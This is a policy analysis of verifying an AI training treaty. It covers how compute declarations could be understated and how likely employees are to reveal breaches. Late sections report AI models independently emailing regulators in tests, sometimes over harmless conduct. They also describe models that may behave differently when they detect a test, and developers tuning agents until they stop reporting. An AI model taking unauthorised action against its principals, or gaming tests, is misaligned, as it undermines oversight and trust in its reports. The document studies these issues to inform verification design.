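No treaty yet prescribes a form for declaring a training run. The draft treaty asks for the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that a treaty might also restrict certain kinds of data or training algorithms, and a developer would then have to declare those too. Dean and Larsen want companies to log who started each job, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window, the code and the datasets. A full declaration would probably look something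 like this:

| Entry | How it could be false | What the verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and dates | Some chips or days are missing | The logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs |
| Total FLOP | The figure is too low | Chip-hours and measured speed; model size and amount of data |
| Starting weights | The report omits earlier training of the same model | Hashes of models declared before |
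| Data | A dataset is missing | Storage records, and a rerun of part of the training |
| Method | The report names a permitted technique in place of a forbidden one | The training code |
| Purpose | The report calls training "inference" | Whether the output went into a later model |
| Test results | Unwelcome results are missing | A log of every test |

### An understated total

Suppose a treaty adopts the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws as a limit. A developer trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which takes the whole reference cluster about 35 days, but reports 0.9×10^26. The reported run would have taken 26 days. The nine-day difference amounts to about 21 million chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

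The developer could say that the cluster was doing something else for those nine days. The verifier would then expect to find nine days of customer traffic, experiments or idle chips in the logs.

Alternatively, the developer could admit to all 35 days but claim that the chips ran slowly, each doing about 3×10^14 FLOP per second, or 30 per cent of its rated speed instead of 40. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. So a verifier that knows only the number of chips and the length of the run can't reject the false total. It also needs the speed that the developer's own monitoring recorded during the run. Engineers watch that speed closely because slow chips waste a lot of money.

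The rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per weight for each token learned gives a second way to calculate the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens, counting repeats, takes 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train. An inspector can count the weights in the finished model, so a developer that reports 0.9×10^26 FLOP also has to claim falsely that it trained on only 30 trillion tokens. The training code and its logs then have to agree with both false figures.

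The verifier also has to choose the period over which it accounts for the cluster's compute. The missing 3×10^25 FLOP is a quarter of the run, but only 2.4 per cent of what the cluster does in a year. Dean and Larsen think that strict auditing could hold the error in a company's compute figures to about 6 per cent, even if the company is trying to cheat. Six per cent of the cluster's year is 7.6×10^25 FLOP, so the missing compute would be within the margin of error of an annual account. Six per cent of the 35 days is only about 7×10^24 FLOP, and the missing compute is four times that amount.

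### The other entries

A developer could report one run as two, each below the limit. As with the post-training cap, the verifier has to add up a model's successive runs. It can match one run's final weights to the next run's starting weights if every declaration includes hashes of both.

Training compute is harder to count when a developer trains a new model on an original model's output, known as distillation, because the two models share no weights. A treaty could reasonably count the original model's compute toward the new model's total or leave it out, but it has to specify which.

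A developer can also report training as inference, and for reinforcement learning that label is partly true. In the earlier example of a developer that generates ten attempts at each task and learns from the best, about three-quarters of the compute went to generating text. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies mark every inference job whose output is used in training. Their sample disclosure lists a separate share for customer conversations that the company later trains on.

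Leaving a small amount of compute out of a declaration can hide an important stage of training. In an article on the problems of compute-based policies, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4o. A declaration without this training would understate the total by less than 10 per cent, but it would leave out the stage that made o1 so much more capable than GPT-4o. Declarations should therefore list each stage of training separately.

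A developer could omit a dataset from its report and still declare the correct total FLOP. A forbidden dataset of a billion tokens would be 0.0025 per cent of the 40 trillion in the example. To detect the omission, the verifier would have to check that the declared data produce the declared model. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because somebody could design data or code to pass such a check.

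Test results can mislead even if every reported number is real. Suppose the treaty forbids any model that solves more than 45 per cent of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and the developer's model can solve half of all such tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, the model will score 45 or lower about 18 per cent of the time by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times with fresh tasks, it has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one passing score to report. To prevent this, developers should have to register each test before they run it and report all the results. The declaration also has to identify the tested version of the model by its hash.

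### What outsiders can work out

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can check the compute figures the developer reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists this as one of the main advantages of basing regulation on compute. A developer that owns its chips has no such provider, so outsiders have to estimate how much compute it used.

Epoch AI estimates training compute in three ways. If a developer has published the model's size and the amount of data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations with the formula above. If it knows the chips and the training time, it multiplies the number of chips by the time and an assumed speed per chip. If it knows almost nothing, it bases its estimate on how much compute other models needed to get similar test scores.

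Each estimate gets a confidence rating, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. For a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, the ranges would be:

| Rating | Margin | Range in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 4×10^25 to 3.6×10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 1.2×10^25 to 1.2×10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 4×10^24 to 3.7×10^27 |

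The false figure of 0.9×10^26 is well within all three. Epoch AI gives the estimate for GPT-4, whose developer never published the details, as an example of a speculative one.

Estimates from test scores also assume that the developer's algorithms are about as good as everyone else's, so a developer with better ones will seem to have used more compute than it did. When Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Kaplan added that public estimates for its models have typically been too high, which may be partly for this reason. Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025, when, according to Willison (2025), it told a writer who had just published a piece on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

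Vladimir Nesov explained in backslashN's discussion thread how his estimate had gone wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3×10^26 FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion weights used per token and 120 tokens of data per weight. After Anthropic's statement, he lowered his assumptions to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, giving about 7×10^25 FLOP. Neither change is outlandish, but together they cut the estimate by three-quarters. Nesov had no independent way to test the statement, so he fitted his assumptions to it. He would presumably have adjusted them in the same way if it had been false.

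Power readings aren't enough to verify a developer's report either. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could roughly estimate FLOP from a data centre's electricity use, but that this might reveal only large violations. The readings also include power used for work other than training, such as serving customers.

### Mistake, disagreement or lie

A reported figure can be wrong because of a mistake, a difference between the developer's and the verifier's definitions, or a lie. The verifier will want to treat these cases very differently, but can't tell them apart from the figure alone.

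Honest mistakes are likely to be common. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept a developer's estimate of training compute if the developer believes it to be within 30 per cent of the reported figure. In the worked example, the true figure is 33 per cent above the reported one, so the developer would have narrowly missed the European standard. Random mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, so if ten reports in a row were too low, the odds against chance would be about a thousand to one. Even that would not prove lying, because a shared bad assumption can push honest estimates in the same direction. The outside estimates of Anthropic's models were mostly wrong in one direction, and nobody was lying.

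Even a count of operations depends on definitions. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips can do about twice as many operations in the same time. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A treaty might instead convert between formats, and a developer that guessed wrong about the rule could be off by a factor of two. The purpose entry is harder to define because the boundary of capability research is fuzzy, as Westover and Sheffield concede.

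To show that a developer lied, the verifier needs evidence that somebody knew the right figure, such as an internal budget with the figure 1.2×10^26. That person may not be the one who signed the report. Dean and Larsen worry about executives who deceive the public and about conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. They would put compute figures into a company's financial disclosures, or some other channel with real liability, partly because the chief executive and the board would then want to be very sure the figures were true.

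A treaty can avoid some of these arguments by making poor records a breach in themselves. The developer in the example would then have to produce the speed measurements for its 35 days, and the verifier wouldn't have to prove why they were missing. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a treaty could define refusing to cooperate with a check as a procedural violation.

### Disputes so far

The public disputes over AI developers' reports in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about definitions. None of the disputes described below involves a proven lie about training compute.

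DeepSeek's report on V3 priced its 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 many commentators took the figure as the cost of developing the model, and others accused the company of misleading people. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on chips at more than $500 million, but the two figures measure different things and could both be right.

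Meta had a harder case to defend that April, when it advertised the second-place ranking of its new Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The ranked version was experimental, tuned for conversation, and Meta had not released it. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and its announcement had used the word "experimental". *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a later paper, counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the site before the launch, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis. A treaty's verifier would face the same two problems with a developer that wants low test scores: the scores could come from the wrong version of a model, or be selected from many results.

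California's SB 53 holds companies to safety plans they write themselves, and it has produced disputes with legal consequences. The law also gives public bodies the power to check what companies disclose, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues think can generate the evidence that later policies will need (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found the model couldn't. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared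 up any ambiguity before the release. Fortune (2026) reported that California's attorney general would say only that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and run the test that decided whether it applied. A treaty that let developers define the terms of their own declarations would have the same weakness.

The Hugging Face hack raised the question of whether OpenAI had to report it. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But a group of state attorneys general said in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have violated state and federal law, and the office of the Iowa Attorney General accused it of playing down the breach and answering vaguely in public. Alabama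 then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to toughen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. The attorneys general quoted press reports that OpenAI's tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. If so, some gaps in a developer's reports may exist because no employee has reviewed the relevant data.

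### Volkswagen's diesel cars

There is no proven case of such a lie in AI, but there is one in the car industry. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States by making false statements to regulators. A carmaker has to certify that each model meets the emission limits and disclose any device that changes how the emission controls work. Volkswagen certified that its cars complied and did not disclose software that recognised the official laboratory test. The controls worked fully during the test but not on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

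The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered this by accident while trying to show that American diesel cars were clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars around California in 2013 with portable instruments on board. On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit on the road.

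The results came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen kept up the deception for another 15 months. It gave regulators false technical explanations and recalled the cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulators found that the updated cars still failed their tests. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why.

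It is still unclear how many people knew. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible, but that is hard to reconcile with the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. According to that statement, engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught. In 2012, engineers explained the software to more senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used. As the investigation drew closer, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted files.

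No employee is publicly known to have told the American regulators about the deception in the nine years after those first objections. One did so in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions, when the regulators were already withholding approval. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later.

The road tests worked because anybody could buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions, but nobody can measure the FLOP used to train a finished AI model. An outsider might notice that a released model is surprisingly good for its declared compute, but the developer would credit better algorithms, which might well be true. The evidence of Volkswagen's fraud was also in the cars it had sold, whereas the evidence of a false training report can be confined to a few files inside one company.

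Test results are a closer match to the Volkswagen case, since a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but an AI model may learn it in training without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer would then be reporting misleading results in good faith.

IAV, a German engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2018 to helping Volkswagen develop the software, so this was not strictly a breach by one organisation. An AI developer wouldn't need outside help to write a false number on a form.

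Withholding approval, as the regulators did with the 2016 cars, would carry over quite well to AI. Volkswagen could keep disputing measurements, but it couldn't sell the new models without a certificate. A verifier that approves large training runs in advance could refuse to approve the next one until the developer accounts for the missing nine days.

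## How likely employees are to reveal a breach

The previous sections' estimates of the chance of a tip all assume that each person who knows about a breach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. That figure is invented, and the true rate may be much lower. For several breaches, so few people need to know that even a 1 per cent rate would rarely produce a tip.

### A simple formula for exposure

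Suppose k people know about a breach, and each has a probability r of reporting it in any given year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − r, and all k of them do so with probability (1 − r)^k. The chance that at least one of them reports is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^k

If each person who knows about a breach independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one of ten people will do so is 9.6 per cent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and for a group of that size the chance would be 94 per cent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance for 287 people falls to 25 per cent.

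Over several years, the exponent becomes k multiplied by the number of years. A secret shared by ten people for five years has the same chance of exposure, about 39 per cent, as one shared by fifty people for one year. The risk therefore continues after a 42-minute fine-tuning run ends, because the people who carried it out can still report it years later. By then, though, the developer may have got what it wanted from the altered model.

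### Why colleagues stay silent together

The formula assumes that each employee decides independently whether to report a breach. But people who know about the same breach tend to have the same managers, own shares in the same company and hear the same justification for what they are doing. If one of them is too loyal or too frightened to report it, the others probably are too.

This makes the most difference in large groups. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report, while in the other half each informed employee has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The average chance per employee is still 1 per cent. A group of ten now has a 9.1 per cent chance of exposing the breach, hardly less than before. But a group of 287 has a 50 per cent chance instead of 94 per cent, because half of the companies would never expose the breach, however many employees knew about it.

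In a large group, people may also assume that somebody else will speak up, which lowers r. Secrecy between teams lowers k, because people can't report a breach they haven't recognised.

The rate also depends on what employees stand to lose and gain by reporting. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. A verifier can make a breach more defectible by offering rewards and legal protection, though bonuses and threats from the developer can have the opposite effect.

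### Estimating the rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure r from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He wanted to know whether a hoax like a faked Moon landing could have stayed secret, given that NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak. For each exposed secret, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

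| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

A group of 287 would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a breach within a year at the lowest of these rates, and about a 7 per cent chance at the highest.

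Grimes meant these rates to be low. He counted the whole staff of each organisation, although far fewer people can have known, because he wanted to show that large conspiracies fail even if their members are very discreet. For the FBI he counted 500 people, but only 28 examiners were directly involved in the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. The same calculation with 28 people gives a rate of 0.44 per cent.

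The choice of cases pushes the estimate the other way. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh it. That may be true of the FBI case, but there is no way to check it in general.

Building on work by the philosopher M Dentith, Hagen notes that the three whistleblowers discovered the wrongdoing because they worked in or for the institution where it happened, and that none of them had taken part in it. A bystander could therefore still expose a developer that chooses its accomplices carefully. Hagen also cites David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. For example, a developer that wants a six-month lead over its competitors succeeds if nobody reports the breach until the seventh month.

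A report also has to reach somebody who acts on it. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals while the study was still running. For a treaty, r should count only reports that the verifier receives and takes seriously.

Statisticians found an error in Grimes's mathematics within days of publication. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) points out that his curves for groups that shrink over time show the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point and used a corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error doesn't affect groups of constant size, so it doesn't change the three rates. A more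 damaging objection in the same discussion is that one of the three rates is over 50 times the other two, so they can't support any general value.

For an AI developer, a rate of about 0.02 to 1 per cent a year for each person who knows seems defensible. The long silence at Volkswagen suggests that 1 per cent is too high for some companies. If forty people knew for nine years, that rate would have left only a 3 per cent chance that none of them reported it. AI researchers may be more talkative than car engineers. One sign of this is that people described the debate over unreleased models to Axios, although talking to a reporter is much less risky than accusing an employer of a crime.

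### How many people would know?

Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the technical papers on three well-known models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out people such as data centre technicians. The lists also cover the development of a model from scratch or a whole family of models, which takes far more people than most of the four breaches would.

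Baker and colleagues also list the kinds of staff who would know about each type of violation. If a declaration is false, the witnesses are the researchers and engineers on the declared project, the managers who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped defeat the verifier's technical checks. If a known cluster does undeclared work, the staff who run it may also notice. A hidden data centre has the most witnesses, because it also needs builders, guards, suppliers, accountants and lawyers. A developer that uses chips it has already declared avoids these extra witnesses.

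The table below combines this list with the group sizes from earlier sections, which are rough estimates. It uses three rates: Grimes's highest, one in a thousand, and one in a hundred.

| Breach | People who know | Chance of a report within a year at r = 0.025% | At r = 0.1% | At r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for one dangerous ability | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning for general capability | 50 | 1% | 5% | 39% |
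| Hidden research with small experiments | 8 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Hidden research with large tests | 30 | 0.7% | 3% | 26% |
| Internal use by five people running many agents | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Internal use across the company | 1,000 | 22% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Misreported training, if few people see the declaration | 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| Misreported training, if the whole team can check it | 287 | 7% | 25% | 94% |

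Company-wide use of a banned model is the only breach with a good chance of exposure at every disclosure rate except the lowest. When only the smallest groups of employees are involved, the chance is poor even if employees are as forthcoming as the earlier sections assumed.

Misreported training has two rows because hundreds of people may know how long a run took, while only a few know what the company told the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view the declarations about their own work. An engineer who remembers a 35-day run would then see that the company had reported 26 days. This could make most of the training team witnesses to the misreporting, since they would already know how long the run took.

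Letting employees see a list of all the runs their company had declared would help a little with undeclared work. An engineer who had kept 1,000 chips going for three days could check whether that job was on the list. This wouldn't help if three people ran the job themselves and told nobody.

### Who exposes wrongdoing in practice

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers picked at random from two public lists of notable cases. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. About 80 per cent of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees, so seniority doesn't always stop people from reporting.

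Two of their findings help to decide whom to count in k. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which suggests that people who know only part of it rarely come forward. Only 20 to 33 per cent (a range because information on some cases is missing) had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, which fits Hagen's point about bystanders.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and about half damaged their careers by reporting. Four received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies. In at least 40 per cent of the cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report.

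Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. The average was about seven, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. Most of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so in a typical case much of the three years probably passed before they found out or after they first spoke up. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation. At an AI developer, an internal report would give management time to delete logs before the verifier heard anything.

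These cases can't show how often employees report, because the sample contains only people who reported successfully. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who knew and kept quiet, but found too little to publish. The sample also favours well-known whistleblowers. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, but the true share is probably higher, since anonymous informants seldom become famous.

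Studies that start from known cases of wrongdoing give employees a smaller role. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used news articles to identify who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, journalists and industry regulators in 13 per cent each, auditors in 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in 7 per cent. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

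Journalists and industry regulators can learn a lot about an ordinary company from its accounts, products and customers. They would see much less of a fine-tuning run on a developer's own chips. Many of the kinds of people who exposed the 83 per cent of frauds that employees did not reveal would therefore have little evidence of an AI breach. Fewer breaches would come to light, though employees might reveal a larger share of them.

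The 17 per cent is also a share of known frauds only. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds at large companies are detected. It compares ordinary companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because those clients came under unusually close scrutiny when they had to find new auditors.

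Tips matter more in fraud committed against an employer. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees provided 55 per cent of the tips, and so exposed a little under a quarter of the cases. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

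The ACFE figures are best read as an upper limit on what a verifier could expect from employees. An employee who reports a colleague's theft is helping the company and can usually expect it to be grateful, but one who reports a treaty breach is accusing the company, perhaps of something its chief executive ordered. Even if employees reported breaches as quickly as they report theft, a year's delay would be far too long to stop most fine-tuning runs.

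### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly the formula can fail. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By the late 1980s, Biopreparat employed around 30,000 people.

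Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, was the first senior insider to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. If 30,000 people knew about the programme, Grimes's method puts the yearly chance of each person exposing it at about 0.0002 per cent, half his lowest estimate. If only 1,000 knew its real purpose, the chance is still only 0.005 per cent. At 1 per cent, those 1,000 people would almost certainly have exposed the programme in its first year.

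Biopreparat used several layers of cover. Some of its staff really did make medicines, and others were told they were working on defences against foreign weapons. The KGB watched those who knew more, and they could not easily leave the country or speak to a free press. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors they could have reported to. Many also believed that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he gave up this belief only after visiting American sites in December 1991. Employees of an AI developer might be just as ready to believe that foreign competitors were secretly breaking the treaty.

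The Soviet government denied Pasechnik's account, and British and American experts who visited several institutes in January 1991 met with evasion. Russia admitted the programme in 1992, the year Alibek left for the United States. The British had a good informant who told them what to look for, but getting that admission still took more than two years and the collapse of the Soviet government.

Biopreparat was a state programme with many institutes, so it is a poor guide to a company that hides a breach from its own government and can't stop its researchers from resigning, travelling or joining a competitor. Biopreparat is a better guide to a developer whose home state knows about the breach and wants it to continue. In a country where the security services would pursue an informant, a verifier should assume that r is close to zero, however many people work on the project.

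### Fewer people as AI does more of the work

The group sizes above assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an open-ended safety research project that AI agents carried out in April. The project investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and success was measured as the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

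People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But the agents designed every experiment. Hidden capability research could be organised the same way, with one person setting the goal and agents doing the rest.

AI also makes employees less likely to discover a breach by chance. Anthropic quotes an employee who used to ask colleagues for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now asks Claude instead. At a developer hiding a breach, this would give colleagues fewer chances to see a script and wonder what it is for.

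Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If the same were true of a training team, GPT-4's team of 287 would shrink to 29. If each member's yearly chance of exposing a breach (r) were 1 per cent, the team's yearly chance would fall from 94 to 25 per cent. If r were 0.1 per cent, it would fall from 25 to 3 per cent.

Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, companies may still employ leaders, data centre staff and people who oversee the AI systems. But a technician who replaces broken chips doesn't know what the chips compute, and a leader who ordered the breach is unlikely to report it. The most useful people to a verifier are probably the researchers and engineers who understand the work but didn't decide to do it, and that group shrinks fastest.

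### AI systems as witnesses

If AI systems replace the human witnesses, they might also report breaches. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report any they see. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the person who removed it would be another potential informant.

Some models have reported wrongdoing without specific training for it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in tests where it had access to email and was told to act boldly, sometimes wrote to regulators about a fictional drug company that was falsifying trial results. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published that November, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues placed a range of models in staged cases of misconduct and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families.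 Models reported much more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was harder or when their tools and instructions gave them other obvious things to do.

Models also report things that aren't wrong. When Anthropic tested 14 models with its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, some tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspected that the models were following familiar story patterns rather than judging harm. Its January 2026 guidelines for Claude tell the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic thought Claude's judgement wasn't yet good enough and society had no arrangements for handling such reports. A treaty could provide those arrangements and authorise reporting, but models would still need training to improve their judgement.

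False reports could overwhelm a verifier. If the 2,000 agents from the internal deployment example each completed 100 tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 produced a mistaken report, the verifier would receive 20 false reports a month from agents running on a small fraction of one developer's chips.

A developer acting in bad faith also has much more control over an AI system than over an employee. It can tell the model that the verifier has approved the work, or give each agent a task too small to reveal the breach. It can run the planned breach a thousand times on a copy with no outside connection, changing the instructions until the copy stops trying to report it. A company can't test its employees' loyalty this way. If changing the instructions isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model to stop reporting, perhaps as cheaply as it can remove other safeguards.

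The exposure formula assumes that witnesses decide independently, which doesn't hold for 2,000 AI agents that share the same weights. If one of them stays silent in a given situation, the others probably will too. Together they are closer to a single witness, whose response the developer has already tested in private.

AI systems may be more useful to a verifier for the records they create. Agents work largely through written instructions, code and messages to each other, whereas a human researcher can carry an idea in memory. A complete log of an AI-led project could therefore be better evidence than a human team's notes. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. He also warns that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if they are small models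 that run on ordinary computers.

The developer controls these logs, so a verifier would need its own copy or a way to detect gaps. The verifier could also test whether a declared model reports violations, and use a hash to check that the developer is still running the version it tested. These measures would work only on models the verifier knows about. If five people ran an undeclared copy with logging off and its tendency to report violations removed, the only potential witnesses would still be those five people.

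## How an employee could report a breach safely

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that assigns jobs to chips on the reference cluster. She notices that a job called "evaluation" ran on 1,000 chips for three days and kept saving new copies of the model's weights, even though testing a model leaves its weights unchanged. A run that size is enough for about 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's post-training cap. She suspects prohibited fine-tuning, though the verifier may have approved the run without her knowing.

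The employee already has enough for a useful report. A verifier would know where to look from the job's number, its dates, the number of chips and the saved copies. Taking the weights or the training code would add little to the report and could lead to legal action against her.

### Whom the law lets her tell

American law gives private-sector employees no general protection for reporting wrongdoing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food, plus state laws and court decisions. For staff at frontier developers, the most important is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

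| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does a treaty breach count if no domestic law forbids it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any law or regulation | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | Only if it causes such a danger or also violates SB 53 |
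| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | AI companies' employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | Only if it is dangerous enough |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Violations of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Only if it also violates one of those laws |
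| China's general reporting rules | People who report to Chinese authorities | Violations of Chinese law | No |

The draft treaty binds states, so until Congress passes a law to implement it, the fine-tuning run doesn't violate any American statute. The engineer would be reporting legal conduct, and her employer could probably fire her for reporting it.

She might be protected indirectly if the developer had publicly claimed to obey the treaty. That false claim could violate California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and section 1102.5 would then apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, accuses OpenAI of violating the same law by misleading the public about how closely it supervised the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack.

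SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when the company has broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for such reports at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An early version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, according to LawAI. The final law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes an engineer who assigns jobs to chips.

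SB 53 could still help an employee if the developer had promised in its published safety framework to stay within the treaty's limits. The developer would violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, so section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the violation.

The federal bill would be the most useful of the American laws. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The bill wouldn't cover every treaty breach, though, since a run slightly over the cap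 may be no more dangerous than one slightly under it.

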